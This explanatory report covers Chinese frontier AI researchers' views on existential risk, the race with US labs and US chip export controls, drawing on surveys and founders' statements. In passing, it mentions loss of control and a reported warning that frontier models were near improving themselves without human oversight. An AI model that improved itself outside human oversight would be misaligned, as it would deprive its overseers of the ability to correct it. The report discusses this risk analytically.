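# How Chinese frontier AI researchers view existential risk, the race with Western labs and US chip export controls

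## The researchers, the labs and the chip rules

Chinese frontier AI researchers design and train China's most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most of them work for a handful of companies in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. Since October 2022, US rules have limited which chips China can buy.

American policy rests partly on assumptions about what China wants from AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, warns in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, that policymakers' picture of China's goals is increasingly unrealistic.

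### The labs and the people in them

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains general-purpose models near the best available level. Six Chinese companies, or teams inside companies, fit that description:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund and drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.
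- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University that makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up that trains language, speech and video models.
- The Qwen team at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group.
- Seed, the research team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The labs have very different amounts of money. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan told a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing, by Transformer's count. Chan adds that the start-ups feel the chip shortage most because they also lack capital. A Moonshot engineer and an Alibaba engineer who complain about chips may therefore be describing rather different situations.

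Claims about what "Chinese AI researchers" believe usually draw on one of three groups. Lab staff are the researchers and engineers, including interns, who work below the leaders of a frontier lab. Lab leaders are the founders, chief executives and chief scientists. Senior scientists are prominent researchers at universities, academies and state-backed institutes who speak on AI, often with some authority, but do not run a company's model team.

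These groups differ sharply on AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work a person can), so one cannot stand in for the others. Transformer reports that the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all voiced the ambition to build it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will get there. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, hold that true AGI must be embodied, meaning able to act in the physical world. Several of the country's best-known labs were nevertheless following the American route to AGI, so Zhu's and Yao's views do not represent Chinese researchers as a whole.

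The speakers' circumstances differ too. A founder who talks about AGI is also addressing investors, possible recruits and officials. A senior scientist who warns of disaster may be entirely sincere, but the warning doesn't commit any company to act, and it isn't evidence of what the engineers who train the models think. Those engineers have less reason to promote anything, and also less freedom to speak for their employers. Founders, scientists and engineers may still agree, since students move from professors' groups into labs and presumably bring their opinions with them, but a claim that they do needs evidence from each.

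Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and public services. According to Transformer, the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. This is good evidence of the state's priorities but weak evidence of what anyone at DeepSeek privately hopes or fears.

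### What the words mean

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is broader and includes very large-scale harm that need not be permanent, such as a pandemic that someone starts with an AI model's help. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can lead to either kind of harm, but so can a model that obeys its user perfectly, for example by helping that user build a weapon. A researcher may take the risk of a pandemic seriously but consider extinction far-fetched, so an answer about one risk should not be treated as an answer about another.

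The term "AGI" is also hard to translate. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and, according to Transformer, is less loaded than the English and suggests broad use across society. A speaker who says in Chinese that their company is working towards it might mean a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything or a model that serves many industries, and often only the rest of the interview can show which.

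Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that a lab needs to train, test and run its models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Many Chinese labs release their models this way, while most of the top American models are closed and available only through subscriptions or paid interfaces. Chan reports that total downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have overtaken those of American ones. Publishing weights also affects risk, because a developer cannot recall them once other people have copied them.

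The hardest word to translate is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". For example, the invented but ordinary sentence "Every model must pass an *anquan* test before release" could mean that engineers check whether the model would help a user make a pathogen, or would behave in ways its makers cannot correct. It could also mean that they check whether outsiders can break into the system or extract users' data. In Chinese AI policy, "security" often includes control of content as well, so the test may be about whether the chatbot produces text that the authorities forbid.

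Chinese officials also use *anquan* when they write about loss of control, so official sources don't settle its meaning either. If a lab has a large *anquan* team, many of its people may be working on dangerous capabilities or filtering political answers. Translators who render the word as "safety" usually don't tell readers that they have chosen one meaning.

### The chip rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that the rules exist to keep advanced chips, and the means of making them, from serving China's military, weapons programmes and human rights abuses. Some in Congress give a broader purpose. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the newest rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China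 Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it will "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

A Chinese chatbot company is a target of the chip controls if their purpose is to protect the US lead in AI, but is only harmed incidentally if their purpose is to limit the Chinese military. Transformer reports that fear of AGI, and of what the first country to build it could do, partly drove the controls from their start under President Biden. The article argues against the idea of a race, and its author has a paper on the same theme, so its account of motives deserves some caution. BIS has cited only military uses and surveillance when explaining its concerns about advanced AI in China.

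The first rule, in October 2022, required licences for advanced AI chips, for items bound for Chinese supercomputers and for equipment to make advanced chips. It covered a chip only if the chip had both high performance and high interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. A fast chip with slower links therefore remained legal to sell. A year later BIS dropped the bandwidth test, as it explained in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly its computing power for its size. The 2023 rule also stopped firms headquartered in China from buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

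Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, kept selling China a weaker model, the H20. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). The government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025). But by July the administration had assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences (Fortune, 2025). It granted some in August, and officials said that they expected 15% of the revenue in return. Nvidia had shipped nothing under those licences when it made the filing that Capital Brief quotes.

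A larger reversal followed in December, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip. BIS formalized this in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which told officials to review each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied when they passed through the US. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese labs give Chinese chipmakers less business when they use American chips.

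Washington had permitted H200 sales to China, but in late February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Washington later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the internet company Tencent, but Beijing restricted imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic processors. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Chinese restrictions therefore seem to have limited H200 sales more than US ones did in 2026. Nvidia still reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October.

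Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in other countries. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of advanced chips, which Chinese firms could then rent. In November 2026 BIS acted against the practice. Its announcement (BIS, 2026) refers to "super intelligence" chips, which is apparently the administration's new name for AI chips and not a claim about AGI. BIS also maintains that the 2023 wording had forbidden such rentals all along, which National Law Review says may surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

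Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators already serving Chinese-owned companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster also notes new licence requirements for chips bound for five further countries, the four Southeast Asian ones and Brazil.

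In the same week, Nvidia announced that it had stopped all shipments of Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rental rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

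| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | BIS |
| 17 October 2023 | US tightens the chip thresholds and covers Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | BIS |
| 9 April 2025 | US tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence | Nvidia |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces a US assurance of H20 licences | Fortune |
| August 2025 | US grants some H20 licences | Capital Brief |
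| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that the US will allow H200 sales | BIS |
| 13 January 2026 | US begins case-by-case review of H200 licences | BIS |
| 24 February 2026 | Commerce official says Nvidia has sold no H200s to China | Bloomberg Government |
| By November 2026 | Beijing restricts H200 imports; about 600,000 chips wait in Hong Kong | Financial Express |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it no longer ships Hopper chips to China | The Straits Times |
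| 19 November 2026 | US rule on remote access through foreign data centres takes effect | Morrison Foerster |

### How far behind the Chinese models are

China's top models "continue to lag behind American frontier models by several months or more", Chan told the House committee on 16 April 2026. He based this on a wide range of industry benchmarks, from mathematics to long tasks that a model carries out on its own, but did not say how he converted scores into months. Because "or more" sets no upper limit and both countries' labs have released models since, the figure is best read as a rough estimate that the Americans lead by months rather than years.

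The gap between Chinese and American labs is narrower than one would expect from their money and chips. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, well above what Alibaba planned to spend over three years, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026. Chan thinks the Chinese labs have stayed close through some mixture of efficient engineering, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He considers much of the engineering real innovation. DeepSeek, for instance, devised a form of "sparse attention" that reduces the computation and memory a model needs, and Z.ai has adopted it.

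It is harder to say how much credit belongs to banned hardware. US officials have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules have never allowed them to buy. The Indian Express describes a recent study that claims to find numerical traces of Blackwell hardware in the published weights of leading Chinese models. If the method holds up, it would be a rare way to check for banned chips without relying on anyone's word.

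Domestic chips fill part of the shortfall. They made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Chan, and about half of them came from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia held 90% or more of the market. Individually, Chinese chips are still well behind Nvidia's best, so Huawei wires many of them into large clusters, which uses more electricity. The near-term bottleneck is manufacturing. Export restrictions keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Its factories make their best chips on older equipment, so more chips fail and each working one costs more.

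## What surveys have measured

Nobody appears to have published a survey of staff at Chinese frontier labs, though a company may have polled its own employees privately.

Existing surveys sampled groups other than Chinese frontier AI researchers. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned students at China's two most prestigious universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Zeng and Sun (2023, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*) collected answers from anyone who opened a link they shared on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The other surveys went to people around the world who had published AI papers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four rounds since 2016, listed in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) contacted people who had posted papers on a large preprint server.

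| Survey | When people answered | Who could answer | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun | May to July 2021 | Anyone with the link | 1,032 |
| AI Impacts, third round | 2023 | Authors at leading AI venues | 2,778 |
| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | Current students at two universities | 1,028 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 |
| AI Impacts, fourth round | December 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | 1,580 |

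Some lab staff probably took part in at least one of these surveys, since they also open survey links and publish papers, but the published results do not report their answers separately. All five surveys closed before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so respondents had weaker models in mind than today's and less reason to see Chinese labs as close competitors of American ones.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

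Corvino and Li recruited through "Treehole" (树洞), online platforms that only current students of each university can use. They paid each respondent a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80) through WeChat, which also stopped people from answering twice, and they discarded respondents from outside the two universities. Their summary lists 510 students from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking University. The percentages in their methodology note imply the reverse, but this doesn't affect the results. About 60% of the respondents were men. Neither university publishes its gender ratio, but Corvino and Li had guessed the same figure for the two campuses from departmental announcements and blog posts, so they left the answers unweighted.

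The students were optimistic, with 80% agreeing that AI "will do more good than harm for society" and only 7.5% thinking that the harms could outweigh the benefits. Men were slightly more positive than women, at 83% against 76%. The Chinese public is similarly optimistic. Corvino and Li cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 78% of Chinese respondents, but only 35% of Americans, saw more benefits than drawbacks, and KPMG's figures are 69% and 35%. The reasons for the students' optimism are therefore probably not specific to people with a technical education. Students who expect AI to do more good than harm may also still see a real chance of disaster.

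The largest majority in the survey, 85.3%, agreed that "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government". American polls cited in the same article found between 55% and 82% in favour of regulation, depending on the pollster and the wording. The students' figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them want the government to regulate any new technology. It also doesn't show why they want AI regulated. The students ranked surveillance and loss of privacy highest among the risks of AI, so many of those who favoured regulation may not have had loss of control in mind.

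Most of the students (60.7%) disagreed with the statement that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 25.7% agreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. Corvino and Li infer that those who disagreed think AI will not be developed safely unless the two countries cooperate. That is the natural reading, but a student who expects AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also have disagreed. The answers also don't make clear whether the students see a race, because people can want to cooperate with a rival as well as with a partner. The Chinese government favours both regulation and cooperation, so some students may have given the approved answer, particularly as they had given a WeChat ID to get paid.

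The students were much less keen on a pause than on oversight. 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems, and 35% supported one. When YouGov asked Americans about the idea in 2023, between 58% and 61% supported it. Corvino and Li also cite a Chinese poll on the same proposal by Zeng's Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing research organisation. In that poll, 27% of respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and about 6% supported pausing all research on large models. Yet 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services.

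Half of the students thought that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third did not. Tsinghua students were less likely to think it would than those at Peking University, even though Tsinghua is more scientific and its students reported knowing more about AI. Belief in very powerful AI may therefore not simply rise with technical knowledge. Corvino and Li compared the universities and the sexes, but not computer scientists with other students, and they did not ask about chips.

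### Existential risk in two rankings

The students ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended) last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI by how concerning they were, existential risk came third, behind surveillance and misinformation and ahead of political tension, inequality and bias.

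The extinction question asks students to compare possible causes of extinction by likelihood alone. The question about AI risks asks them to compare possible outcomes of AI by how "concerning" they are, which mixes how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be.

A student could consistently rank AI below nuclear war and pandemics as a cause of human extinction, yet rank existential risk above bias among the risks of AI. For example, she might put the chance of extinction this century at 2% from nuclear war, 1% from a pandemic and 0.2% from AI. She might also be almost certain that companies will use biased hiring software, but find even a 0.2% chance of extinction more concerning because extinction would be so much worse.

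Neither ranking shows how likely the students thought an AI catastrophe was, since an item can come last in a list of grave dangers or third in a list of mild ones. Corvino and Li came closer to measuring this when they asked how worried the students were that AI could eventually threaten the human race. They count 17% as agreeing and 64% as disagreeing that AI could pose such a threat. But the question was about worry, so some of the 64% may think the threat is real but remote.

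The low ranking for AI does not seem to be unique to China. Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, asked US adults a nearly identical question about causes of extinction, and AI came last there too. In the YouGov poll, 44% of Americans called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. The gap between that figure and the students' 17% is a poor measure of how far the two countries differ, because the students' figure measures worry rather than perceived likelihood.

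### The Chinese survey on strong AI

Zeng and Sun found that 68% of their respondents thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, far more concern than Corvino and Li found. Zeng and Sun defined "strong AI" as AI that matches humans in every aspect of intelligence or surpasses them. Both work on AI ethics, and Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is one of the senior scientists.

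Much of the gap between 68% and 17% probably comes from how the questions were worded. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses a risk, which invites respondents to imagine that such a system already exists. Someone who puts the danger at 1% can truthfully answer yes. The same person could tell Corvino and Li that they are not worried, either because 1% seems low to them or because they doubt that anyone will build such a system. The two surveys also reached different people three years apart, with the release of ChatGPT in between, so the effects of wording, population and time cannot be separated.

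About 14% of Zeng and Sun's respondents were AI scholars and 15% worked in AI research and development. The rest came from other natural sciences, the humanities and social sciences, and other occupations. The research and development group, about 150 people, is the closest match to Chinese lab staff in any of these surveys. But they answered in 2021, before DeepSeek and Moonshot existed and before the US issued its chip rules. Zeng and Sun report that people in AI were less convinced of the existential risk than people outside it, so the share among AI professionals must be below 68%.

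The sample also included 63 people with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies, who took part at those bodies' invitation. Of these, 72% saw an existential risk, compared with 68% of the whole sample. The difference means little, because even if the 63 were a random sample of distinguished scientists, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points in either direction.

Even so, 77% of respondents said that people should develop strong AI, mostly citing productivity, convenience and freeing people from work. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of respondents must have both believed in the risk and supported development, since 68% and 77% add up to 145%. A researcher's decision to work on AGI is therefore weak evidence that they think it is safe.

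In Zeng and Sun's survey, 89% of respondents chose a date for when strong AI would appear. The most popular choice was 2050, and the last option was "after 2120". Corvino and Li misread the result, writing that around 90% believed strong AI would only appear after 2120, which would make Chinese opinion look extraordinarily sceptical. Zeng and Sun's own list of key findings is confusingly worded, which could explain the mistake.

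### International surveys of AI authors

In every round of its survey, AI Impacts has asked researchers who have published AI papers about extinction. In the latest round, the median respondent gave a 10% chance to future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was about 18%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

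The median in 2023 was 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also gives 5% for both 2016 and 2022, on a related question about outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median therefore held steady for seven years, then doubled to 10% in about one. But the sample also changed, and many respondents answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% with few answers in between.

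None of these figures is for China, and Portfolio gives no breakdown by country. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, comes closest by comparing people who earned their first degrees in Asia with those who earned them in America. The comparison is of limited help even for a general picture of Chinese opinion, because Asia includes India, Japan and South Korea, and a Tsinghua graduate who now works in California counts as Asian.

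The global figure may also be a poor description of views at frontier labs in any country. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and removed people it had invited by mistake. The researchers who ran the survey think that staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. Engineers from a Chinese lab may well be among the 1,580, but nobody can tell whether their views differ from the median, or in which direction.

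Wording can change answers substantially, even within one survey. Respondents in the latest round gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. The researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year difference. Answers about extinction also seem sensitive to phrasing. AI Impacts mentions another study in which researchers were asked a similar but not identical question, and the median was 2% instead of 5%.

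O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London object to this way of asking. In their view, AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and leaves respondents no room to describe risk in their own terms. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In their own survey, they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories. Only 3.4% of the replies fell under existential risk. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, ahead of misuse and misinformation.

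AI Impacts defends its method in its *FAQ*, to which O'Donovan and colleagues refer their readers. It explains that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes similar to extinction. Three versions produced a median of 5% and the fourth produced 10%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one oddly phrased question produced the result. It does not really meet the London group's objection, because respondents had to estimate the chance of an extreme outcome in all four versions, and rewording the question does not help someone who thinks that nobody can sensibly give such a number.

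The open question also has weaknesses. It allows only one worry per respondent, so a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but sees fake videos doing damage every day may well name the videos. The survey also counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although all three border on loss of control. Together the four categories come to a little over 10% at most, or less if some replies were counted in more than one. Some respondents who named malicious use could also have had a catastrophic risk in mind, such as an engineered pandemic.

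The two surveys agree more than the dispute over them suggests. In both, harm to public information ranks above rogue AI as a concern. Portfolio reports that 83% of AI Impacts' respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern about AI making false information easier to spread, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers seem to regard extinction as a real possibility but worry more about other harms. The 3.4% doesn't imply that they think the risk is negligible, nor does the 10% median imply that it dominates their thinking.

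Of the people who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, 8%, or about 300, named China. The paper gives no separate results for them. The questionnaire was only in English, so it probably missed researchers who are less comfortable in the language. Of all respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, while respondents in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If a similar split exists in China, a mostly academic sample would overstate the concern inside the labs. Geopolitics was the main worry of just 0.2% of respondents, or around seven people. That may be as close as these surveys of authors come to measuring views on a race, but it is weak evidence, because someone can believe that two countries are racing and worry more about something else.

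### What a margin of error covers

The students' answers look precise. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where *p* is the share who give a certain answer and *n* is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when *p* is one half. With 1,028 respondents it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/1,028), or about 3.1 percentage points. For the 60.7% who rejected the statement about safe AI without cooperation, the range would run from about 58% to 64%.

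This calculation covers sampling error, the chance differences in who ends up in the sample. It assumes that every student at the two universities was equally likely to take part. But Corvino and Li's respondents selected themselves. They were on Treehole during three days in April and chose to answer questions about AI for a few yuan. The real uncertainty about students is therefore larger than 3 points, though there is no formula for how much larger.

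Lab staff raise a different problem, coverage error, which arises when a survey leaves out some of the people whom its results are supposed to describe. A DeepSeek engineer who had already graduated had no chance of taking part. If someone uses the student figure as an estimate for lab staff, the error has two parts:

(survey result − true share among students) + (true share among students − true share among lab staff).

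With 100,000 randomly chosen students, the margin of error would fall to about 0.3 points, but the error from surveying students instead of lab staff would stay the same. Corvino and Li would have got 60.7% from the students whether 30% or 90% of lab staff rejected the statement about cooperation.

It is hard to guess whether people who join companies that aim for AGI worry more or less about powerful AI than the average student. They may take it more seriously and so worry more, but they may also have convinced themselves that it is safe, or have seen models fail often enough to find talk of extinction silly.

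Evidence from inside the American and British labs has the opposite weakness, because it comes from the right people but they were not sampled systematically. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published this year with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at roughly half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, with too many from safety teams.

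Even a small survey of engineers at Chinese labs would be a large improvement. A random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether most of them take the risk of extinction seriously, though not to detect a modest difference from American engineers.

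## What founders and chief scientists have said on the record

Several lab leaders have talked at length about AGI, American rivals and chips, to journalists, investors and industry audiences.

| Speaker | Role | Date | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder of DeepSeek | May 2023, July 2024 | Interviews with Waves, part of the business news site 36Kr |
| Tang Jie | Founder and chief scientist of Z.ai | 10 January 2026 | AGI-Next summit, Beijing (talk and panel) |
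| Yang Zhilin | Founder and chief executive of Moonshot | 10 January 2026 | AGI-Next (talk) |
| Lin Junyang | Technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen | 10 January 2026 | AGI-Next (talk and panel) |
| Yao Shunyu | Senior AI researcher at Tencent | 10 January 2026 | AGI-Next (panel, remotely) |
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder of DeepSeek | 20 May 2026 | Closed meeting with investors, leaked in July |
| Yao Shunyu | Chief AI scientist at Tencent | 5 June 2026 | Tencent event, Beijing |

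### Liang Wenfeng's interviews with Waves

Liang ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer model, for years before he gave a public interview. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said he had set up a separate company, DeepSeek, to build his large models because they had no direct connection with finance.

The second interview came out in July 2024, six months before R1, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated translation of it. DeepSeek had just set off a price war among Chinese model makers with its cheap V2 model. Most of its competitors were copying the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and concentrating on applications. Waves asked Liang why he hadn't done the same. He replied that Llama was good enough for a company that wanted to sell products quickly, but DeepSeek was aiming for AGI and needed new designs that would get more out of limited resources.

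Another reason he gave was that China, now that it was richer, should contribute instead of freeriding. He said the country had spent thirty years waiting for better hardware and software to arrive from the West. In his view, Chinese companies had enough capital for original research but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people to do it.

Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the world's best labs to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to less efficient model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to learning less from their data. He cited no measurements, so this is an informed guess. If he was right, inefficiency made the chip shortage worse. At that efficiency, a lab with a tenth of a rival's chips would get a fortieth of the results.

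Even so, Liang thought the real gap was between originality and imitation, because a country that only imitates will always follow. He said OpenAI was "not a god" and would not necessarily stay ahead. But he spoke more about joining a global effort than about beating anyone, and ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's mission statement is about curiosity and doesn't mention competition, safety or the stakes for humanity.

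Waves then asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise funds. Liang said that money had never been the problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He brought up chips unprompted, which suggests they were on his mind. But few other founders could have said that about money. High-Flyer was paying for DeepSeek and had stockpiled 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

Liang expected AGI in "two, five, or ten years", and in any case within his lifetime. He said that even his colleagues disagreed on how to get there. Neither Waves nor Liang brought up whether AGI might be dangerous, so the interview is not evidence that Liang thinks it is safe.

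### What Liang told investors in 2026

Two years later, Liang did raise funds. On 20 May 2026 he spoke to investors online for nearly four hours, and in July a transcript began to circulate. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which reprinted it, warns that the recording was transcribed by software and edited by an AI tool without separating the speakers, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text. But institutions that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content when the newspaper reporters 李 and 温 (2026) checked with them for *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had also already reported the main message two days after the meeting. The transcript is therefore probably reliable on Liang's general views and less so on exact figures and phrasing.

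Liang described progress towards AGI as a staircase. The previous year's step was reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and the current one was agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The next step would be continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. He expected that a model with this ability could do everything people can, including developing its own next version. He called that point a "singularity" and said robots would come after it.

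According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang said that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to help build the one after it, which he considered the fastest route to AGI. He gave no date and admitted that nobody had yet made continual learning work. When an investor asked whether there would be a critical point, he said no, but added that progress could become non-linear as AI sped up AI research. That answer does not fit easily with the word "singularity", by which he may have meant a stage that labs enter gradually.

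CNBC's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) reports that about two weeks after the meeting, the American lab Anthropic cited the same prospect as a reason to slow down or pause, warning that frontier models were close to improving themselves without human oversight. None of the 13 exchanges that The Low Down published is about danger. Investors asked the questions and The Low Down selected them, so the omission is weak evidence of what Liang privately believes, though it suggests that the investors were focused on other topics.

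Liang also intends to keep publishing DeepSeek's strongest models. If he does that and reaches his "singularity", DeepSeek would release the weights of a model that can develop its own successors, and it could not take them back. Nobody in The Low Down's selection asked him about this either.

Liang's explanation of the gap with American labs had changed since 2024. He now attributed it to compute, and said differences in talent, models and applications all stemmed from that. He estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time and the largest Chinese ones only tens of billions. The leading American labs do not publish such figures, so he was presumably guessing. To train a model of that size, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting any for research. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford this even if it spent all 50 billion yuan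 (about $7.4 billion) it was raising.

虎嗅网 summarises DeepSeek's holdings as about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, apparently meaning Nvidia's H series. According to ChinaTalk, the analyst Dylan Patel guessed in 2024 that the company had far more, at 50,000 or more Hopper chips. Patel was only guessing, but a low figure also suits a founder who is asking for money. DeepSeek has reason to be discreet about its hardware too. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that the US government had flagged the company as a national security risk but had held off adding it to a trade blacklist.

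Compute may well explain part of the talent gap, as Liang argued, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so learn less. But his own answers show that it doesn't explain everything. Asked about the later stages of training, he said the main gap was in high-quality data labelled by people. American labs had started labelling earlier, and Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and neither money nor chips could speed it up much.

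Liang also became more hopeful about Chinese chips. In 2024 he said many domestic chip projects struggled because they lacked a technical community like Nvidia's and got their information second-hand. By 2026 he thought the industry could overcome the chips' reputation for poor software within a year, leaving production capacity as the only real bottleneck. DeepSeek was adapting its software to Huawei's 950 chip. He still hoped to buy chips "at a reasonable price" rather than design his own.

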